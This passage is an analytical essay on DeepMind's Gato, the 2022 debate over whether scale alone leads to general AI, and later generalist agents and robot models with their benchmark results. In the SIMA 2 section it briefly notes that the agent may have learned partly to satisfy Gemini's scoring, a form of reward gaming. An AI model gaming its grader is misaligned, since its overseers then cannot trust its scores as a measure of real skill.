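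DeepMind came closer to answering this with an experiment in simulation, again using networks of 364 million parameters. At this size, training on a broader mix of data hurt performance at stacking. The network trained only on stacking adapted best overall to new block shapes. After fine-tuning on a single episode, it matched an agent that had learned by offline reinforcement learning from 35,000 episodes with the test shapes, and it did better with more. A network trained only on control data also beat the one trained on the full mix, both before fine-tuning and when fine-tuning data was plentiful. The researchers concluded that Gato might not be using what it had learned from text when it adapted to robotics.

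A later DeepMind system supports the same conclusion. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) used Gato's basic architecture but trained it on robot data. A version that had learned only stacking and building tasks reached 88% on the blue-on-green task with the same 500 demonstrations, and 82% with just 100. The 28-point lead over Gato can't be attributed to narrower training alone, because this network also processed images differently, was given a picture of the goal, and had already trained with this set of blocks, which Gato had not. Gato, however, had the extra simulated demonstrations. Still, the result shows that a network can adapt well to this task without having learned to chat or play Atari.

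The experiments show strong transfer between tasks that share a body, a viewpoint and most of the necessary movements. Transfer between control tasks in different domains was modest where it appeared. Transfer from text and images to control ranged from helpful on the apple task to harmful on assembly and boxing. These results give reason to expect that a broadly trained agent will learn close relatives of its old tasks with little extra training. They give much less support to the idea that training on any task helps an agent learn every other task.

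### What three model sizes can support

De Freitas would presumably have responded to weak transfer by proposing a larger network. DeepMind trained three versions of Gato, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The researchers scored each version on the training tasks relative to expert performance, then averaged the scores within each domain and across domains. After the same amount of training data, the larger networks scored clearly higher.

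This supports scaling over a 15-fold range of sizes, but not much of a forecast beyond it, because very different curves can pass close to the same three points. Suppose the three networks had scored 50%, 60% and 66% (invented figures). A steady gain for every tenfold increase in parameters fits these scores to within one point and predicts about 94% for a network 100 times the size of Gato. A curve that gradually levels off at 91% fits them exactly and predicts about 80%. Choosing between these curves would require testing more sizes, preferably much larger ones. The real scores are also for tasks in the training data, so the improvement might mean only that a larger network can store more skills.

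The researchers tested whether size helps with adaptation, using simulated stacking with new shapes. The smallest network was clearly the worst, and the full-size Gato generally needed fewer episodes than the others. The middle network got worse after fine-tuning on a single episode, probably because it learned the peculiarities of that episode and lost some of its general skill. The trend supports de Freitas's view, but it comes from a family of tasks that was heavily represented in Gato's training, and transfer within that family was already strong at the smaller sizes.

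DeepMind reported results on the four held-out tasks at only one model size. Running them at the other two sizes would have meant training about ten more networks. Boxing, where earlier training had hurt performance, would have been the more informative case. If the harm had shrunk at each larger size, there would have been some reason to expect a still larger Gato to benefit from its varied training. If the harm had stayed the same, adding parameters would have looked unlikely to help.

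## The critics' examples of failure and the dispute over scale

DeepMind's experiments did not settle whether a much larger Gato would learn new tasks more easily. Gato's critics in 2022 mostly argued instead from the mistakes that it and similar systems made and the kinds of learning they lacked. Their objections to de Freitas varied considerably, and some have held up much better than others.

### Five critics of 2022

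Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wrote the best-known reply, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*. He called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and countered it with a series of errors by AI systems. In one example, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut riding a horse but had trouble drawing "a red cube on top of a blue cube".

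The cubes test compositionality, the ability to understand a whole from its parts and how they fit together. "A red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words, so a system that only tracks which words occur can't tell them apart. Marcus wrote that such failures had not changed since the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Steven Pinker described them in 1988. He said he would go straight to a neurologist if one of his children routinely made these errors. He concluded that AI might need a "fundamental rethink", and he favoured adding symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit representations.

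The cube example is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Marcus noted that an older OpenAI model had done better than DALL-E 2 on the same prompt, so at least part of the problem came from DALL-E 2's particular design rather than from neural networks in general.

Tristan Greene, who had compared Gato to a console with 600 games stored on it, argued in the magazine Undark that June that an AGI should be able to obtain its own data. He likened deep-learning models to librarians, who are only as good as their libraries. His best guess was that AGI would arrive in the early to mid 2100s. His objection is about how a system learns, so correcting individual mistakes would not answer it. It applies well to Gato but not to neural networks in general, since most of the specialist systems that Gato copied had obtained their own data by trial and error.

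In MIT Technology Review's article *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool*, Jacob Andreas of MIT made the related point that a general AI would adapt to tasks unlike those in its training, and he thought the field was "still quite far" from that. He also said that bigger models would still lack "lifelong learning", in which a system taught something once would grasp the implications and use them in every later decision. Gato's weak transfer between domains supports his point about adaptation. He was surely also right that adding parameters does not make a network keep learning after its training ends. But de Freitas had asked for "smarter memory" and "on/offline" as well as size, so this objection applies more to his slogan about scale than to his full list of what was needed.

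Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher, made the most modest criticism. Marcus quotes him as seeing "very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone" would reach human-level generalisation. Shanahan was judging the evidence from Gato, not the limits of scale, so later systems could not prove him wrong. His remark bears most directly on whether de Freitas was engaging in hype, because Shanahan worked at the same company and drew a much weaker conclusion. Two of de Freitas's co-authors on Gato were cautious too. Jackie Kay told MIT Technology Review that forecasting AGI was like predicting the stock market, and Scott Reed called AGI "very hard to predict".

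In *Scaling False Peaks*, the software writer Kevlin Henney (2022) compared Gato to a false summit, a lower peak that climbers mistake for the top. As an earlier example, he cited researchers in the 1950s who thought that translating Russian into English would take little more than a dictionary and some templates. He added that growth usually forces a change of organisation. A small business can run on spreadsheets, but it cannot grow to the size of Amazon just by making them bigger. He also thought current methods wasteful, estimating that training GPT-3 took about a hundred times the energy a brain uses in a lifetime.

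Henney allowed that Gato might be a false summit on the right path, in which case researchers should keep climbing, or a local maximum, from which they would have to climb down and start elsewhere. His analogy doesn't show which is true, but it does imply that further progress would at some point need a new method, a prediction that later events could test.

### The Bitter Lesson

De Freitas ended his thread by approvingly citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods that make better use of growing computing power eventually do better. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Sutton named search and learning as two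 methods that keep improving with more computation. If he was right, general methods would also overtake hand-built machinery for symbols.

GPT-3 had recently given this view some support. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network and that the benefits of size had continued, although many people had expected them to shrink. Gwern took this as evidence that neural networks generalise better and show new abilities as they receive more data and computing power.

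Marcus thought Sutton "only half right". He accepted most of the history but called inferring future success from past success "sheer inductive folly". He also pointed out that browsers, spreadsheets and nearly all other software still consist of knowledge that people encoded by hand.

Past success is evidence, though, as Marcus said, not a guarantee. A method that has worked for Go, speech recognition and language should be considered more likely to work on the next problem than one with no such record. Marcus also relied on induction when he reasoned that certain errors would persist in larger networks of the same kind because they had persisted from 1988 to 2022.

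### Alexander and Marcus in June 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander tested whether the errors persisted. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he describes giving the newest version of GPT-3 nine prompts that Marcus had used in January 2020 to show the failings of its predecessor, GPT-2. When one prompt described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 had given the total as five, while the newer model gave three. The newer model got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly one marked them. Alexander then tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and scored the newer version at 4.5 out of six.

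Alexander concluded that critics and developers were in a cycle. A critic shows that a model fails at something trivial and says the task requires real intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. He added that Marcus might still be right that these models lacked something essential, but the examples could not show it if each new model got them right.

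In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models had improved and that some of his examples no longer made them fail, but he denied that the general problems had gone away. He and his collaborator, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, had listed weaknesses in physical, social and biological reasoning, among others, and Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" in any of them. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many new failures of the same kinds within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

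Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the new model had got worse at others. Retesting only the failures can also make an unchanged model appear to improve. A model that answers each of twelve questions correctly half the time, at random, will miss about six, then get about three of those six right when asked again. When Davis ran the full set of questions, he found fewer absurd answers and some newly correct ones, but some answers had got worse, and the overall improvement was much smaller than Alexander's sample suggested.

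The retest was also a poor test of the effect of model size. Alexander described the newer model as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further on human feedback. Some, perhaps most, of the improvement came from the additional training.

The pattern Alexander described still continued. GPT-4 gave good answers to most of the 15 questions that Marcus and Davis had published to show GPT-3's failures. In February 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of US states, and its free model, GPT-4o, left several out. OpenAI's o1 model, already available for $20 a month, listed all 50.

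In his second essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that larger networks might overcome these failures. GPT-2, with about a billion parameters, reasoned badly, while GPT-3, with about a hundred times as many, reasoned noticeably better. He put the human brain at 100 trillion parameters, a figure he admitted was "irresponsible". Given the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, he could not see how anyone could rule out success for a network the size of a brain. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a very small sample, but her result still weakens the argument that silly mistakes reveal a missing faculty, since five-year-olds grow out of them without acquiring a new part of the brain.

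In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that he had called the failures evidence, not proof. He put a 90% chance on AGI needing a paradigm shift, meaning a new basic approach, while Alexander's prediction implied 60%. He put an 80% chance on symbol manipulation being part of it, compared with Alexander's 34%.

Alexander, the leading defender of scaling in this exchange, also thought it more likely than not that AGI would need a new approach. He described himself as close to 50-50 on whether deeper pattern-matching would grow into an understanding of the world. Both men gave scaling much lower odds of producing AGI than "The Game is Over!" implies.

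### How the image bet ended

Alexander had also made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who believed that image generators failed at compositionality because they had no internal model of the world. They agreed on five prompts, including a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail and an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win $100 if, by 1 June 2025, a model that drew ten pictures for each prompt got at least one right in every detail for three of the five. Gwern would judge any disagreement.

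Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed victory in September 2022, after Google's Imagen model had drawn the scenes with robots in place of people. Readers protested, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his staff to grade the pictures. The staff accepted one scene out of five, and Alexander withdrew his claim. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the later results.

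| Date | Model | Scenes right | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing that he had won |

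In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), forecasters gave a 90% chance that Chen would accept a win during 2023, but he did not. Surge AI reported that DALL-E 3 still couldn't put bells on tails, lipstick on foxes or keys in mouths.

The terms favoured Alexander. Vitor said as much in a comment on Marcus's newsletter, because counting only the best of ten pictures made the task too easy. A short calculation shows by how much. Suppose a model gets each picture right only one time in ten. The chance of at least one correct picture in a set of ten is

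$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65,$$

and the chance of that happening for three or more of the five prompts is about 77%. A model that was wrong nine times out of ten would probably have won the bet.

Alexander reported that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, which was far better than the terms required. A model that drew each scene correctly half the time would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing this. Gwern was a known believer in scaling, so readers have reason to check the pictures themselves, but even Marcus agreed that Alexander had won.

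Marcus disputed the claim that AI had now mastered compositionality. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. He asked GPT-4o to draw a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. It failed four times in a row. Alexander himself had found that GPT-4o could not quite draw a fox in lipstick reading a newspaper and holding a basketball, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's beak.

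Memorised prompts can't fully explain GPT-4o's success, though. Marcus himself found that it also got a scene right that was not one of the five, in which a scientist at a nightclub held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. His stage scene tests compositionality, because it requires several things in the right arrangement, but it also requires animals with the wrong number of parts. A model trained on countless images of bears with one head may fail at this even if it interprets the sentence correctly.

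Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The models have improved since. Marcus had titled one of his 2022 essays on image generators *Horse Rides Astronaut*, and in April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. But a single good picture is weak evidence of how often the model succeeds, and the deadline for Marcus's prediction is still a year away.

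### What one failure can prove

A failure on an easy question proves that a system isn't perfectly reliable, which is useful to know before trusting it with anything important. To show how unreliable the system is, a critic also has to report how many questions it took to find the failure. Marcus and Davis were unusually open about this. OpenAI had not given them access, so they used other people's. They asked GPT-3 about 150 questions and DALL-E 2 only 14, and published all the results.

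A determined critic can find failures in almost any system. If a model answers 99% of the critic's questions correctly, there is still a 78% chance that it will make at least one mistake in 150 attempts. A model that answers 70% correctly will make about 45. Either can give the critic a failure to publish, and a reader who sees only that example can't tell which model produced it. Marcus expected GPT-4 to make fewer glaring errors per attempt than GPT-3. That is a large concession about the models' progress, but it is consistent with the claim that they are missing a faculty.

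To show that models lack a faculty that more scale won't supply, critics need to say in advance what those models will be unable to do. Otherwise they can dismiss any success as memorisation or luck and treat any failure as confirmation. The developers' supporters can likewise explain away any failure by saying that the next model will fix it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name a task that GPT-3 did badly and that GPT-10 would also do badly if nobody added new ideas. Marcus replied that if a GPT-10 that was "just bigger" could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives, he would post a video admitting he was wrong. That is a real commitment, but the "just bigger" condition makes it almost impossible to test. OpenAI has never built a GPT-3 that is merely bigger, because it kept finding other ways to improve its models.

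Alexander gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would beat a ten-year-old on practical reasoning. This prediction comes closer to a usable test because it specifies a kind of question and a human standard, but someone would still need to write new questions, fix their number and allow one attempt at each. Marcus rejected the prediction because "deep-learning-based" could describe a hybrid with a dozen other mechanisms. His objection is fair if the dispute is about method, but a model that passed would still disprove the view that such systems would keep making the errors of 2022.

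### What drove progress after 2022

The simplest version of the scale claim is that training larger networks to predict more text would be enough for artificial general intelligence. Developers call this training stage pretraining and measure it by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Gato's training reduced the same kind of quantity.

After pretraining, developers have increasingly trained models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning on a problem with a checkable answer, such as one in mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. A model trained this way can also use more computing power on each question by writing a longer chain of reasoning before it answers.

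Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published figures that help to separate these contributions. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that pretraining loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the losses of four OpenAI models beside their scores on an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
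|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at prediction than either of them but scored only 10 points more than GPT-4o. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models differed in other ways and nobody has published what each improvement cost. Still, it is hard to conclude from these models that better text prediction caused most of the improvement between 2024 and 2025. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

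Pretraining still mattered. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) relays his loss figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

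The loss has also been falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka took the data as confirmation that pretraining had not levelled off. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, so the figures may be less informative about a model's grasp of other subjects.

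A company can reduce a model's loss with better data or a better training method, as well as with a bigger network and more data, so a falling loss is not necessarily evidence for scale either. Kaplan writes that better methods, rather than more computing power, have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods.

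Tool use is harder to count as evidence for either side. In *Closer to AGI?*, Loukides (2022) doubted that scale could correct errors of fact, and gave the example of an article by GPT-3 about the United Methodist Church. To get details right, such as how the church's general conference meets every four years, a model might need church records that make up a tiny part of any training set. Loukides asked whether a general system would need a million such specialised collections, or a billion. A model that can search the web needs none of them, because it can look up the answer. It can also do a long sum by writing and running a short program.

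Marcus deserves some credit here. Search engines, spreadsheets and programming languages are full of the hand-written knowledge that he said Sutton undervalued. In 2022 he also said it would be a paradigm shift if language models became one component of a larger system that could store and retrieve symbolic propositions. A model that keeps notes in files and runs programs comes fairly close to that. But these models learned through training when to use a tool and how to write the program, without hand-built rules for reasoning about the world. That fits de Freitas's view that neural networks could learn to handle symbols without special machinery.

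### Did pure scaling fail?

Marcus has argued since early 2025 that the dispute over scale is settled. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) wrote that the industry had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that more data and processors would produce AGI, and that pure scaling had not worked. He accepted that extra computation when a model answers would help for a while, chiefly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate large amounts of verified training data, but he doubted that it would help much with open-ended real-world problems. That December, in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead*, he cited growing doubts at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, where Sutton himself had expressed serious concerns about the current approach.

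If pure scaling means making GPT-3 larger and changing nothing else, Marcus is right that it didn't produce AGI. He is probably also right that developers adopted other methods partly because size alone was giving disappointing returns for its cost. But this doesn't show that the approach would eventually have failed, since nobody took it to its limit. The December obituary was also badly timed if it was about pretraining, since Cotra and Denain date the acceleration in OpenAI's loss to February 2026.

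De Freitas's defenders can reply that he never proposed pure scaling. Marcus acknowledged this in 2022, writing that the name "Scaling-Uber-Alles" was "not entirely fair" because de Freitas knew that size was not enough. In his 2025 article, Marcus quoted the thread again but replaced most of the list with "[etc]", omitting "smarter memory" and "INNOVATIVE DATA". A model that learns from its own successful reasoning is arguably using innovative data and learning online.

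This defence clears de Freitas of one error but makes his claim much less interesting. A list that includes memory, efficiency, new kinds of data and new ways of learning covers most of what AI researchers do, so almost any advance that didn't rely on hand-built symbols would have confirmed it. The list didn't mention training models to reason or letting them think for longer, so it was a weak forecast of what came next. Henney's more general prediction, that growth would require a change of process, was rather more accurate.

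Sutton's essay also fits the later history better than the slogan does. Reinforcement learning is learning that scales with computation, and a model that tries several lines of reasoning before it answers is doing something like search. "The Bitter Lesson" discusses both learning and search, which are different from making the network bigger.

Marcus and Alexander both thought a paradigm shift was likely, and whether reasoning models count as one depends on how one defines the term. They changed how developers train and run a model, but the network underneath is usually still a transformer. Marcus had put the odds of reaching AGI with scaling and the existing network designs at under 20%, so by his standard the question is whether the design has changed. Alexander allowed the first AGI to differ from the systems of 2022 about as much as those differed from the systems of 2015. That is a generous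 allowance, because researchers invented the transformer between those dates, in 2017.

Marcus now focuses mostly on the industry's finances. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that competition has driven prices down, that profits remain elusive and that the boom may be near its end. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. He still considers the models unreliable and poor at following instructions, but allows that they may be improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars invested.

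This claim differs from his 2022 argument about the cubes, which was that neural networks lacked something that more scale would not provide. Improvement could be too slow to pay for itself even without such a gap, and a fall in share prices would not be evidence of one. Investors can lose money on a technology that works if they pay too much for it or if competition removes the profits.

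## Whether later generalist agents overcame Gato's limits

When de Freitas said that only scale remained, he was talking about an agent that played games and moved a robot arm, so progress in language models only partly tests his claim. The claim also depends on whether training on many different tasks helps an agent learn a new one. Gato quickly learned new tasks that closely resembled its old ones, but its wider training often did not help and sometimes hurt.

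Google's Multi-Game Decision Transformer, also from 2022, played only Atari games. Training on 41 games helped it learn five others from a small amount of data, so Gato's trouble with boxing doesn't reflect a general rule about Atari. Jack of All Trades (JAT), the open-source version of Gato, had no such success in unfamiliar environments.

Open X-Embodiment, a collaboration between robotics laboratories, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot in 2023. In laboratories with little data of their own, a network trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the laboratories' existing methods. Some of that gain may have come from the network's design rather than the extra data. In laboratories that already had plenty of recordings, training on the pool did not improve the same network but did improve a much larger one, which supports the idea that a small generalist network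 lacks the capacity to learn everything it is trained on.

DeepMind's 2024 agent SIMA followed written instructions in 3D video games. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports a later test of that agent on 50 types of task in Minecraft, a game it had never played. It managed two of them, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider.

### Starting from a model that can already see and read

Gato began with random parameters and learned language, pictures and control together, mostly from control data. Developers build most later agents by taking a vision-language model already trained on a vast number of web pages and pictures, then training it further on recordings of actions. Roboticists call the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

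The way actions enter the network has changed much less. *OmniActor* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides each component of a robot's movement into equal bins, as Gato did, and assigns each bin one of the language model's least-used tokens.

In *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents*, Szot, Mazoure and colleagues (2024) measured how much the new starting point matters. Their Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) controls robots, plays games and operates phone apps. For this experiment they used a small version with about 500 million parameters. They compared training on every domain with training only on the tested domain, and starting from pretrained parameters with starting from random ones.

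| Test | All domains, pretrained | One domain, pretrained | All domains, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects in unfamiliar simulated houses | 57.0 | 54.5 | 9.0 |
| CALVIN: robot arm, unfamiliar instructions and background | 48.0 | 35.5 | 0.0 |
| Procgen video games (% of expert score) | 24.5 | 23.7 | 7.4 |
| Android apps | 50.5 | 48.9 | 14.1 |
| BabyAI grid world | 84.7 | 82.1 | 44.4 |

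Training on every domain raised GEA's score in all five tests, but by less than three points in four of them. With about 200 episodes per test, chance could easily produce a gap that small in any one test. The 12.5-point gain on CALVIN is harder to attribute to chance. GEA's training data included many other robot-arm recordings, so this gain looks like the transfer between related tasks already seen in Gato.

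Pretraining made a much bigger difference, between 17 and 48 points. The experiment probably overstates this difference, because the researchers trained these networks briefly and on only a third of their data, and a network without pretraining needs longer to learn. But the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

Szot and colleagues found that pretrained image processing mattered more than pretrained language for picking up objects. The agent succeeded 34.5% of the time when they kept only the image-processing part of the original model, compared with 9.5% when they kept only the language part, which was about the same as keeping neither. The agent needed both parts to operate phone apps.

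Pretraining did not help in every domain. The full GEA, with seven billion parameters, reached 32.7% of expert performance on Atari, while Szot and colleagues put Gato at 31% and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer at 85%. On Atari, GEA was trained only to imitate experts. In three other domains it was also trained by trial and error, and its scores rose sharply, for example from 60.5% to 82.5% on picking up objects.

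Mixing different kinds of training data can also still hurt performance. Yang and colleagues found that an agent trained on both computer screens and robot arms did worse than agents trained on only one of them. They compared the directions in which the two kinds of data pushed the network's parameters. The directions were similar in the layers near the input, which interpret the picture and the instruction, but diverged near the output, where the network chooses an action. Yang and colleagues therefore shared the early layers and gave each kind of task its own later ones, and the combined agent then beat both single-purpose agents. Gato used the same layers for everything, so a similar conflict may explain some of its poor transfer, though nobody has tested this on Gato. Separating the later layers also makes an agent less general, because somebody has to tell it which kind of task it faces.

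### SIMA 2 in games it had never played

SIMA 2 is DeepMind's fullest test of the new approach in games. The SIMA Team trained Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's main language model, on recordings of people playing in ten virtual environments, and then with reinforcement learning. The resulting agent plays from the screen image using a keyboard and mouse, with no access to hidden information from the game.

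The team then tested SIMA 2 in two games it had never trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, against the original SIMA's two. Each type had 15 starting points and the agent did not have to succeed from all of them, so this is not a 52% success rate. The web is also full of writing about Minecraft, so Gemini had learned a great deal about the game before playing it. ASKA, a Viking survival game first released in June 2024, is a cleaner test, and SIMA 2 also beat its predecessor there by more than ten points.

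People who had never played these games succeeded 19% of the time on a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% on a sample from ASKA. The SIMA Team concluded that the agent's first attempts were approaching a human beginner's. But the researchers could use only each person's first attempts, because people learned how the game worked within two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out the ability to learn quickly from a little experience, which Greene and Andreas had found missing from Gato.

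Neither game training nor a general language model worked well without the other. The original SIMA was trained on games but had no general language model. Gemini without game training succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 2 also differed from the original in other ways, including reinforcement learning, so it is unclear exactly how much of the improvement came from Gemini.

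SIMA 2 also partly answers Greene's complaint that a general system should obtain its own data. In one experiment, Gemini watched videos of SIMA 2 attempting a fixed set of tasks in the game ASKA and scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the scored attempts. At first it reached the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. By the end it passed all of them, with a higher average score than experienced players, though it may have learned partly to satisfy Gemini's scoring. In a second, more convincing experiment, Gemini also chose the tasks. The resulting agent got much further through the game than the original, building a shelter within an hour while a person gave it instructions.

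The extra training weakened some of the abilities SIMA 2 inherited from Gemini. Compared with the original model, it scored 8% lower on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and almost 20% lower on a science test. The team calls these losses minor, but losing almost a fifth is significant for an agent promoted as a generalist.

### What happens when somebody moves the camera

Many robot researchers report scores on LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks on which generalists had fallen short of single-task experts. Leading models complete more than 95% of these tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

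The researchers also tested the robots with larger changes. When told to put the salad dressing in a basket, a robot picked up a tin of alphabet soup that the researchers had swapped in for the dressing. When they removed the dressing altogether, the robot reached for the spot where it used to be. The robot still fetched the dressing when the instruction was "xxx". Under some changes, such as moving the objects, models that had scored above 90% fell to zero. The most robust of the three models, π0.5, still succeeded 38% of the time in one group of tasks.

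*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing one condition at a time. The table gives the success rates of two of them, in per cent.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Arrangement of objects | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 |
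| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT's good score with reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, the robot did about as well as before in one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the soup, it usually still went for the soup.

These models started from pretrained language models, so they could originally tell soup from sauce. But an agent can stop using what it learned in pretraining. If the scene alone always reveals the task, a robot can do well in further training without using its instructions. The SIMA Team mixed Gemini's ordinary training data with the gameplay data to reduce this kind of loss of earlier abilities.

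Newer models handle changed conditions much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a robot model that succeeds 98.2% of the time on the original LIBERO and 87.8% across the LIBERO-Plus changes. It succeeds 96.2% of the time with an altered starting pose, the condition that had reduced π0 to 6.6%. It still has trouble with changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of the objects. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a second model scores 96.75% on LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, with no extra training for the altered conditions. Both models still fail far more often under changed conditions, the first almost seven times as often and the second about six times.

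### Language models at the controls

The SIMA Team concluded in 2025 that training on text and images alone does not produce competent physical action. By the autumn of 2026, general-purpose language models were controlling robots better than most models built for that purpose.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was very good. A single demonstration by the developer's own staff is weak evidence, but independent tests soon followed.

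In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

DeepMind's researchers had wanted Gato to learn a task without any change to the network's parameters, but they never achieved this. The design tests something close to that ability. It allows only five practice runs, whereas Gato needed hundreds of demonstrations to stack different blocks, although Gato's robot was real and this one is simulated.

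XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and that GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, succeeded 41.2% of the time. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the evaluation company Playground, ranks language models first and second among all robot controllers. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Playground still classifies most tasks on real robots as unsolved.

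How much of this is the language model's own skill depends on whether a separate controller runs the motors. Anthropic found that models mostly fail when they have to move a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pre-trained controller. The model then decides where the robot should go, and the controller keeps it upright. The difficulty of direct control may also explain why Gemini did so badly in SIMA 2's games, where it had to produce every key press and mouse movement itself.

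The results are the best evidence so far that broad training transfers to physical tasks, and they fit de Freitas's view better than anything Gato did. But they are not a clean test of that view, because OpenAI employs roboticists and may have trained Astra on robot recordings. If it did, less of the skill came from text, pictures and code.

### Ninety-six per cent on a production line

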